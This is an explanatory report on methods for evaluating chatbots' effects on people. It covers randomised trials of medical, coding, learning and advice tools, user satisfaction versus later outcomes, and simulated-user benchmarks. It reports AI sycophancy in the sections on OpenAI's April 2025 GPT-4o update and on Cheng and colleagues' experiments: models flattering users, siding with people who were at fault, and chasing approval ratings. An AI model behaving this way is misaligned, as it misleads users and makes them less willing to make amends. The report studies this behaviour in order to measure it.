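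The most serious limitation of the Oxford trial is that all three models are from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions or present fewer, clearer options, and those were the two points where information was lost. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford design with models from 2026. The newer medical studies are not substitutes, because the rheumatology trial used medical students, Li and colleagues tested another 2024 model without a usual-care group, and Google's study had no comparison. The Oxford trial is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions by its users, but we can't infer much from it about how well people would do with a current chatbot.

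### METR's first trial with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks on large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

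The AI tasks had slightly longer forecasts by chance, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with the equation

ln *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* ln *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^*β* − 1. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Without the adjustment, the difference would have been 34%.

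The programmers believed AI had made them faster. Beforehand, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. By that later estimate, a task that took 100 minutes without AI would take 80 minutes with it, but the actual figure was 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

The programmers misjudged AI's effect, although they judged time fairly well in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. One possible reason for the error is that AI made the work feel easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output.

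In 54 recordings of tasks assigned to be done without AI, the researchers found three uses of it, and programmers didn't use AI in 16.4% of the recordings where it was allowed. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it. Participants also reported their own times, which could have been inaccurate, but for the same tasks the slowdown was 25% by the lengths of the recordings and 24% by the reported times.

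The result applies to experts working on large projects they knew well, using tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI slowed programmers down more on familiar kinds of work, and they warn against applying the figure to new or small projects.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect had changed.

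The design had stopped working because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

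Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the average speedup look too small. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 40% on half of them and by 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 22.5%. If the programmer keeps 25 of the tasks with the larger saving out of the study, the average over the remaining 75 is only about 17%. Losing enthusiastic programmers from the study has the same effect.

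This argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI helps with, and the first trial gives some reason for doubt. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) checked this assumption with data from the second trial. On tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, it cut the time taken by an estimated 12%, compared with 5% on other tasks. This supports METR's view of the bias, but TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no margins of error.

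TFD also made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI was unusually helpful to them. This gave a saving of 20%, compared with 6% in the data as a whole. The assumptions were chosen to favour a large saving, and no analysis of the submitted tasks can show what happened on the tasks that programmers withheld.

Measuring time had also become harder, because programmers now often left an AI agent running while they worked on something else. Counting the whole wait as time on the task would make AI look slower than it was, and leaving out the time spent supervising the agent would make AI look faster than it was.

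### What technical workers report

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates when asked how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant work quick to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but that doesn't matter much to the project.

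Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The increase over time is plausible, but the levels are uncertain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and respondents who used AI more reported larger gains. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

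METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious. The survey did not measure anyone's work, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The second trial's estimates imply that returning programmers worked about 1.22 times as fast and new programmers about 1.04 times as fast, far below the survey's threefold figure. The people, tasks and tools differed between the two studies, so the difference doesn't measure how much the survey's respondents exaggerated. The first trial remains the clearest evidence that people's beliefs about their speed can differ from their measured speed, because it recorded both for the same people.

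### When nobody wants to be in the control group

The more people depend on a tool, the harder it is to find a representative group willing to go without it, because those who agree will tend to be the people who lose least. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that paying heavy users to work without AI would be expensive.

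METR lists several alternatives. The table compares the main ones and adds Li and colleagues' approach, in which everyone gets the tool.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Short, well-paid experiment | More people accept a few days without AI | Costly, and misses effects on long projects |
| Same set tasks for everyone | Participants can't withhold tasks | Tasks may not resemble real work, and heavy users may still decline |
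| Randomise people for all their work | Participants can't choose tasks to suit the condition | More refusals and departures, and a larger sample needed |
| Give everyone the tool and randomise training or the version | Nobody has to go without | Can't show the effect of having the tool at all |
| Usage and work records | Covers many people doing normal work | Heavy users may differ from others in skill or type of work |
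| Survey | Cheap and broad | People may misjudge the effect |

Work records can reveal problems that a study of individual programmers would miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains. Without random assignment, we can't tell from the data how much AI contributed to these changes.

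Whether a study needs a group without AI depends on the decision it will inform. A company choosing between two AI tools can randomly give each half of its staff one of them, with no need for such a group. Measuring what AI contributes overall requires a group without it, best recruited before everyone uses the tool routinely. For example, the company can offer the tool to a random half of the staff first and to the others three months later. Once people rely on the tool, a short experiment with set tasks and good pay is probably the best substitute, provided the evaluator reports how many people refused to take part and how much they already used AI.

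## Choosing measures of experience: satisfaction, self-report and later outcomes

A trial with enough participants and a fair comparison can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot helps pupils learn fractions. The evaluator could ask the pupils whether they liked it or whether they learned anything, count how often they came back, or test them a week later without the chatbot. The four results can conflict even if all are accurate.

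| Measure | Examples | Good for | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: what people say they like | Star ratings, thumbs up or down, a choice between two versions | Finding answers that annoy or fail people, judging tone and ease of use | People like agreement and novelty, and can't mark down faults they don't notice |
| Self-reported effect: what people believe happened to them | "It saved me an hour", "I followed its advice" | Events that nobody else observed | Poor memory, a wish to please the researchers, no view of the counterfactual |
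| Behaviour: what people do | Returning, accepting a suggestion, copying an answer | Covering many people without asking them anything | People may act from habit or for lack of an alternative |
| Later outcome: what an independent test shows afterwards | An exam without the chatbot, a doctor's examination | Claims about lasting benefit or harm | Expensive, people drop out, and the test may miss what users wanted |

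Users know what they were asking for, which gives them an advantage over hired raters, who judge answers written for someone else. But users can't tell whether an answer is true from how pleasant it is. Continued use is also an imperfect sign that a tool helps, since most programmers in METR's first trial kept using an AI editor that had slowed them down.

Participants' wish to please researchers matters most when it differs between groups. If everyone in a trial exaggerates their improvement by the same amount, the exaggeration cancels out in the comparison, but it may not when one group gets an app and the other gets nothing. The trial described in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025) gave 486 students either a well-being app or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. Students with the app know that the researchers hope it works, so they may exaggerate their improvement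 more than students who know they are still waiting for help.

"Did the chatbot make you less lonely?" requires people to infer a cause they can't observe. An evaluator can instead ask both groups in a randomised trial "How often did you feel lonely this week?" and compare their answers to estimate the chatbot's effect. For loneliness, this is about as close as an evaluator can get to an independent test.

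### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

Beforehand, OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, including those of the tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version. The test recorded thumbs up and down, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the model.

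Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

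The A/B test covered satisfaction and behaviour, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone measured how the conversations affected users. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and down, so the test's satisfaction figures partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to get and were not an independent check. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment did not isolate the effect of any one change.

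OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full return to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its review process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- The checks before release include tests for sycophancy.
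- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some releases may have an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction should catch flattery that users grow tired of, but it would miss flattery they go on enjoying, so it doesn't replace measuring how flattery affects them.

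### Sycophantic advice and willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both what people thought of sycophantic advice and how it affected them. They first compared answers from 11 models with people's answers, and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

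Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US followed. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

| Outcome, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic replies | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
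|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

People still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more inclined to use it again. An evaluator who recorded only quality ratings and whether people meant to return would have picked the model that left people less willing to make amends.

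Nobody observed whether participants actually apologised, so the evidence about conduct consists of their intentions and the letters they wrote to the other person. In the letters, 75% of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. This means they can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already judged that the character the participant played was in the wrong, so less willingness to apologise was a worse result. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous ones, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

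### Practice with a chatbot, then an exam without it

In one education study, a later test reversed an earlier result. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to give hints rather than answers.

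The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with textbooks. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. These percentages are relative to the textbook group's scores, so if that group had scored 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the GPT Base group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group about 91 in practice.

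Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor largely avoided the loss, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against reading this as a gain in what pupils could do unaided. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice but did no better on the exam.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but then reduced their persistence and performance once they worked alone. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more in the short term from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active-learning classes.

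Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a learning gain with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students in a randomly chosen half of the labs could use AI. All students then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

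| Measure | Without AI access | Gain with AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) |
| Essay written with AI available | – | 0.34 standard deviations |
| Essay a week later, without AI | – | 0.24 standard deviations |

Only the second essay could show learning by itself, because AI may have written part of the first. The estimates are imprecise, because a simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations. The drop from 0.28 to 0.21 could easily be chance. Adjusting for what students knew beforehand can narrow the margin, but not by enough to tell whether the gain was fading.

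The two trials differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI access spent about as much time learning, on average, as students without it, and they most often used the chatbot to explain concepts. In the Turkish school, pupils were solving practice problems, and GPT Base could give them the answers.

Contractor and Reyes also report that the advantage faded for students who had AI do the writing, but this comparison is weak. Only about 70% of the students with access used AI, and 9% of those users, roughly seven people, had it do the writing. These students also chose to work that way, and may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

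Students' beliefs about the effect were sometimes accurate. At the end of the trial, both groups estimated how much AI access had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students with access gave estimates close to the measured effect, while students without access overestimated it. People may judge an effect better after taking a test than after a practice session, although this trial did not test that explanation.

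### Personal advice and well-being two weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether advice from a chatbot improves people's lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 people who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and GPT-4o was given one of eight sets of instructions for these conversations. A control group talked about hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

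Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The paper's abstract gives this figure without a comparison, but it needs one, because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies said the same. The chatbot also made some suggestions about hobbies, so part of the 59.5% may be accurate, and poor memory or a wish to please could account for some of it. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is better evidence of the effect of discussing a problem than the 75.6% is.

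On a five-point scale, people who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on their feelings about one point higher than people who said they hadn't. The gap was almost the same in the hobby group (0.98 points, compared with 1.00), so it probably had little to do with the personal problem. A survey of advice-takers alone would make the higher ratings look like a benefit of personal advice.

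Luettgau and colleagues also combined several questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to their starting point, than people who had discussed a hobby. The difference did not last: at follow-up it was 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Measuring only on the first day would have suggested that personal advice was slightly harmful.

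Between 6% and 8% of participants in each condition developed clearly worse symptoms of anxiety or depression. The rate was much the same in the control group, whose members had talked about hobbies. Without that group, someone might have blamed the advice for the worse symptoms.

The trial compared two kinds of conversation with a chatbot. It had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so it can't show whether using a chatbot is better than either. Each person had one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies, so the result is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot every night during a crisis.

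### Loneliness, dependence and heavy use

In a longer study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

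None of the randomised conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects remain possible. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't test whether having one makes people lonelier.

The finding about heavy use is of a different kind. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, but nobody had assigned them to use it more. There are at least three explanations:

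- Heavy use may have made people lonelier or more dependent.
- Lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more often.
- Something else, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, may have caused both.

Part of the link with problematic use may also come from the measure itself, since questions about problematic use tend to cover excessive use. Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start helps with the second explanation but doesn't account for later changes. For example, a person whose life gets worse in the second week may then become lonelier and use the chatbot more.

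Researchers could test the first explanation with a randomized trial. For example, they could send daily reminders to a random half of the participants, or set a daily limit for that half, and compare the two halves regardless of how much each person used the chatbot. Without such a trial, heavy use is a reasonable sign that a person may need attention, but poor evidence that reducing use would help.

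### Novelty and repeated use

A *novelty effect* is a reaction to a tool's newness that fades as people get used to it. It can make a first session look better or worse than later ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations for one group and on a survey completed beforehand for another. A control group got no personalisation.

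After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the control group was, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Willingness rose in every group over the five days, and it rose faster with the survey-based chatbot. By the end, about half of the gap between that group and the control group had closed. A one-day study would have missed this change and might have concluded that personalisation makes people less willing to take advice.

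Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know people too soon. This explanation doesn't fit the group whose chatbot had memories so well, because on the first day that chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and they acknowledge that these may explain the initial difference.

Participants in all three groups also felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it more competent and useful. The ratings rose at about the same rate with and without personalisation. A company that gave everyone a personalised chatbot and compared the first day with the fifth would have attributed the whole rise to personalisation. Even the effect of repeated use is uncertain, because no group answered the same questions for five days without a chatbot, and the analysis left out people who stopped early.

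Self-reports also differed from behaviour. People who used the memory-based chatbot didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, but the amount of personal information in their messages rose faster. Someone concerned about privacy would need to count these disclosures, since people may not notice that they are disclosing more.

Five days is still short, and longer studies tend to be less controlled. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers eleven quarters of activity on a commercial mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. Without randomised access to AI, the study relies on differences in how easily AI can answer each problem and in whether students work under supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Its length and scale make it a useful complement to the trial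 in Turkey, though other changes affecting the same problems could have contributed to the results.

A school trial from spring 2025 lasted longer than most experiments. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, it followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of private schools in Turkey. The draft report, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", was released in June 2026. Sungu, who also worked on the earlier trial with pupils, suggests that teachers may be using AI to replace their own preparation, with very little checking. Because this trial studied teachers' use of AI, it can't show whether the effect of pupils' own use grows or fades over a term.

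How long students use AI is also separate from how long afterwards they are tested. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found that the length of the intervention made no significant difference to its effect. A ten-week course with AI can still end with a test on the last day, which doesn't show what students remember the following term.

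### The case for satisfaction

Satisfaction is still a useful measure, because users know things about their own aims that an evaluator doesn't. A pupil may want help finishing a tedious worksheet without wanting to learn from it, and an adult who declines to apologise may have good reasons. An evaluator who decides that exam marks or apologies are what counts is also making a value judgement, which the users may not share.

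Satisfaction ratings are also easy enough to collect from everyone, in every language and after every update, whereas an exam or a follow-up survey reaches a few hundred people. Low ratings are often the most informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a cluster of them can reveal a fault that no one had thought to test for.

Some claims are about satisfaction itself. If a developer claims that people enjoy a storytelling chatbot, the evaluation needs to measure their enjoyment, and no later test could show that they were mistaken about having had fun. The same is largely true of claims that an answer was easy to read or that its tone was welcome.

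The argument from respect for users is weaker when they lack the information to judge. A person who rates medical advice usually does not yet know whether it was right. Asking again once the person knows the consequences shows more respect for their judgement than the first rating did, and so does telling people what the model was doing. Participants in the sycophancy experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", and they might have rated it differently if they had known that the researchers had set it up to agree with them.

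### Combining measures and choosing a follow-up

Evaluators should choose the main measure to suit the claim being tested, and name it before collecting data. For a claim about learning, health or conduct, that measure should be one that isn't affected by how much people like the tool. High satisfaction then can't make up for a poor later outcome. Satisfaction still matters when the outcome is good, because people may stop using a tool they dislike and so lose its benefits.

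Where non-users gain nothing, the two combine by multiplication:

average gain = share who keep using the tool × gain among those who do

Suppose a strict tutor raises marks by eight points for pupils who keep using it, but only a quarter of the class do. The average gain across the class is two points. A more popular tutor that raises marks by only four points, but keeps three quarters of the class, produces an average gain of three. Randomly assigning whole classes to the tutors and comparing all the pupils' marks captures this difference, because it includes the pupils who gave up. Comparing only the pupils who stayed would favour the strict tutor, and those pupils might have done well anyway.

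When measures disagree, averaging them into one score hides the disagreement. An evaluator should report them separately and find out why they differ. In OpenAI's case, the testers' unease conflicted with the A/B test results, and a day spent reading the new model's replies to people in distress might have shown which to trust.

The length of follow-up depends on when the benefit has to exist. The table gives some examples.

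| Claim | Main measure | When to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People enjoy the chatbot | Satisfaction | After the first session, and again until ratings level off |
| It teaches mathematics | A test without the chatbot | Straight after practice, and when pupils next need the material |
| It eases loneliness | The same loneliness questions in every group, including one without the chatbot | Before, during and at the end of use, and some weeks after access ends |
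| Its advice improves relationships | Reports from the other person as well as the user | Once people have had time to act on the advice |

At least three measurements are usually worth taking: one before use, one soon after it starts, and one at the time named in the claim. An extra measurement between the last two can show whether a novelty effect is still fading. The evaluator should fix the dates in advance to avoid stopping when the result looks best.

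Later effects tend to be smaller, so they need more people. For an outcome measured in standard deviations, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference to detect. An immediate effect of 0.28, as in Contractor and Reyes's first test, takes about 200 people per group. If the effect falls to 0.21 after a week, the number rises to about 360, and if it falls to 0.14 after a term, to about 820. If a fifth of the participants are likely to drop out by then, the evaluator has to recruit about 1,020 per group at the start.

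## Replacing people with simulated users

Studies with people take months, and some would put participants at risk, so evaluators often have a language model play the user. This *simulated user* gets a persona, such as a 16-year-old with an exam on Friday, and a scenario with a goal. It exchanges several messages with the model being tested, and a model judge then scores the transcript.

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulator, built to test AI interviewers, that gives each simulated participant 200 invented memories. When the interviewer asks a question, the program picks the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a model uses them to write an answer.

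A simulator lets a developer test every model in the same situation and repeat the whole evaluation after each update. No real person is harmed if a model gives bad advice to a simulated teenager in a crisis. Simulation can also be very cheap, but the price varies widely. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to imitate users, and $205.20 with the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher figure is about $2 per conversation, slightly more than the Oxford medical trial paid its participants per scenario, although recruiting and supervising people costs extra.

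### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* applies this method to 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes one behaviour; 460 describe desirable ones, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful ones, such as making a value judgement on the user's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three situations for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version, giving 4,854 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in each scenario with ten models, producing 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

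The simulated user also had the hidden aim of making the tested model fail. In one example, the simulated user plays a learner who can't decide between a design course and a programming course. It presses the model to choose and might mention an enrolment deadline in the third turn. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Because these figures concern different behaviours, the gap doesn't prove that harm is harder to avoid. Individual models ranged from 59.2% to 75.1% on desirable behaviour and from 29.8% to 68.4% on avoiding harm, and results also varied by subject.

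| Subject | Desirable behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

None of the ten models passed a single conversation on any of seven metrics about intruding on users' planning. The researchers want to audit the scoring rules before anyone treats this as a fault the models share.

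The automated judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Nineteen outside experts assessed 18 of the 809 metrics, but only four metrics had several reviewers for the same conversations. At nine conversations per metric, the 83.3% seems to rest on 36 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. On those four metrics, pairs of experts gave the same verdict only 44.4% to 73.3% of the time.

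Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were also among the ten tested models, and ranked third and second respectively on desirable behaviour. They may simply be good models, but judges sometimes favour their own answers, so it would be worth repeating part of the evaluation with a different simulator and judge.

### From model behaviour to effects on people

ImpactBench is an output evaluation, because no person used a tested model in any of its 48,540 conversations. According to its limitations section, it measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves". Passing a metric on supporting users' agency therefore doesn't show that a model makes anyone more independent. The researchers also warn that the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios are stress tests. Experts on the team reviewed 86 conversations and rated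 71% of them as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model.

The researchers reasonably claim that the benchmark allows consistent comparisons between models on behaviours that experts consider important, and that anyone can inspect the transcripts behind a score. The public website is easier to misread, since its "AI Nutrition Label" gives each model a letter grade for "Overall Impact". A parent could mistake a B− for a finding about the model's effect on children.

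How much we can learn about people from a metric depends on separate evidence that the behaviour it measures affects them. The sycophancy experiments provide that evidence for flattery. Without such a study, a metric relies on expert opinion about what is good for users.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Then 31 simulators played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer-service agent for both groups, and it completed 63.6% of the tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators.

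Simulated customers gave too much detail. A real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", while a simulator would supply a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in one message. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. People were also more likely to blame the agent when a conversation went badly. The simulations therefore did little to test whether an agent could work out what a vague or irritated customer wants, which is much of the job.

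The people in this study were also playing a role, so real customers may differ from them. The automatic check on success was crude too, since people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it. But both groups faced the same check, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

A simulator that is harder for assistants isn't necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained simulators on real users' messages and found that assistants did substantially worse with them. Zhou and colleagues also found that assistants succeeded less often with four specialised simulators than with people, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes introduced itself at the start as a customer service agent. Newer simulators are better,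 but real conversations still had a 28.2% lead in naturalness over UserLM-2.0.

Simulated users also vary too little. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent completed 50.6% of retail tasks with American speakers of standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The success rate with a single simulated customer can't match both figures. It also depends on which model plays the customer. The same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two releases could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

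The same study reports that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent completed none of them with simulated users and 30.8% with people. The researchers had chosen those tasks because the agent failed all five attempts with a simulated user. It would probably have completed some of them on a sixth attempt, whoever played the customer, so the gap is partly due to how the tasks were chosen.

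A simulator may also share the habits of the model it tests. Two models trained on similar text may phrase requests alike and make the same assumptions, so the simulator seldom sends a message that confuses the tested model. There is little evidence that this inflates scores. When GPT-4o played both customer and agent, Seshadri and colleagues measured 67.8% success, the second lowest rate among their four simulators. *AutoSim* (2026) reports that a model simulating people searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message in the style of an assistant, while real users wrote 12.8. But the same model's judgements of which results were relevant still ranked search systems much as human assessors did.

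### Predicting how people will respond

Even if a simulator gets the average right, the simulated users may react to different things than people do. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 simulated conversations with conversations that 290 people had in the same scenarios. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a motive to hide something. For example, a sales agent could profit by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. GPT-4o played both sides of the simulations. The study also varied the AI's traits, including whether it revealed its reasoning to the user.

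In the hiring simulations, the user's personality had the most influence on the results. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. In the sales scenario, revealing the reasoning lowered a model judge's ratings of the AI's truthfulness in the simulations but raised them in conversations with people. The people themselves rated the AI as less truthful when it revealed its reasoning.

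Part of the difference in personality effects may come from the design. The researchers instructed simulated users to be high or low in agreeableness, whereas only 25 of the 290 people scored low, so there was less variation in real personalities to affect the results. The comparison of AI traits is fairer because the researchers assigned those traits for both simulated users and real people. But each combination of scenario and AI traits had only about 12 people, and the analysis included no significance tests.

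Every message from a simulated user is an implicit forecast of how a person would react to what the tested model just wrote. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) looked for studies that test such forecasts directly. To qualify, a study had to assign an action, observe a real person's response, and score a forecast that used the action but not the response. Of 113 works published between 1999 and 2026, nine measured people's responses to an assigned action in their main evaluation, and only two of those also scored such a forecast. One studied learners in an educational game, and the other studied people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language models qualified.

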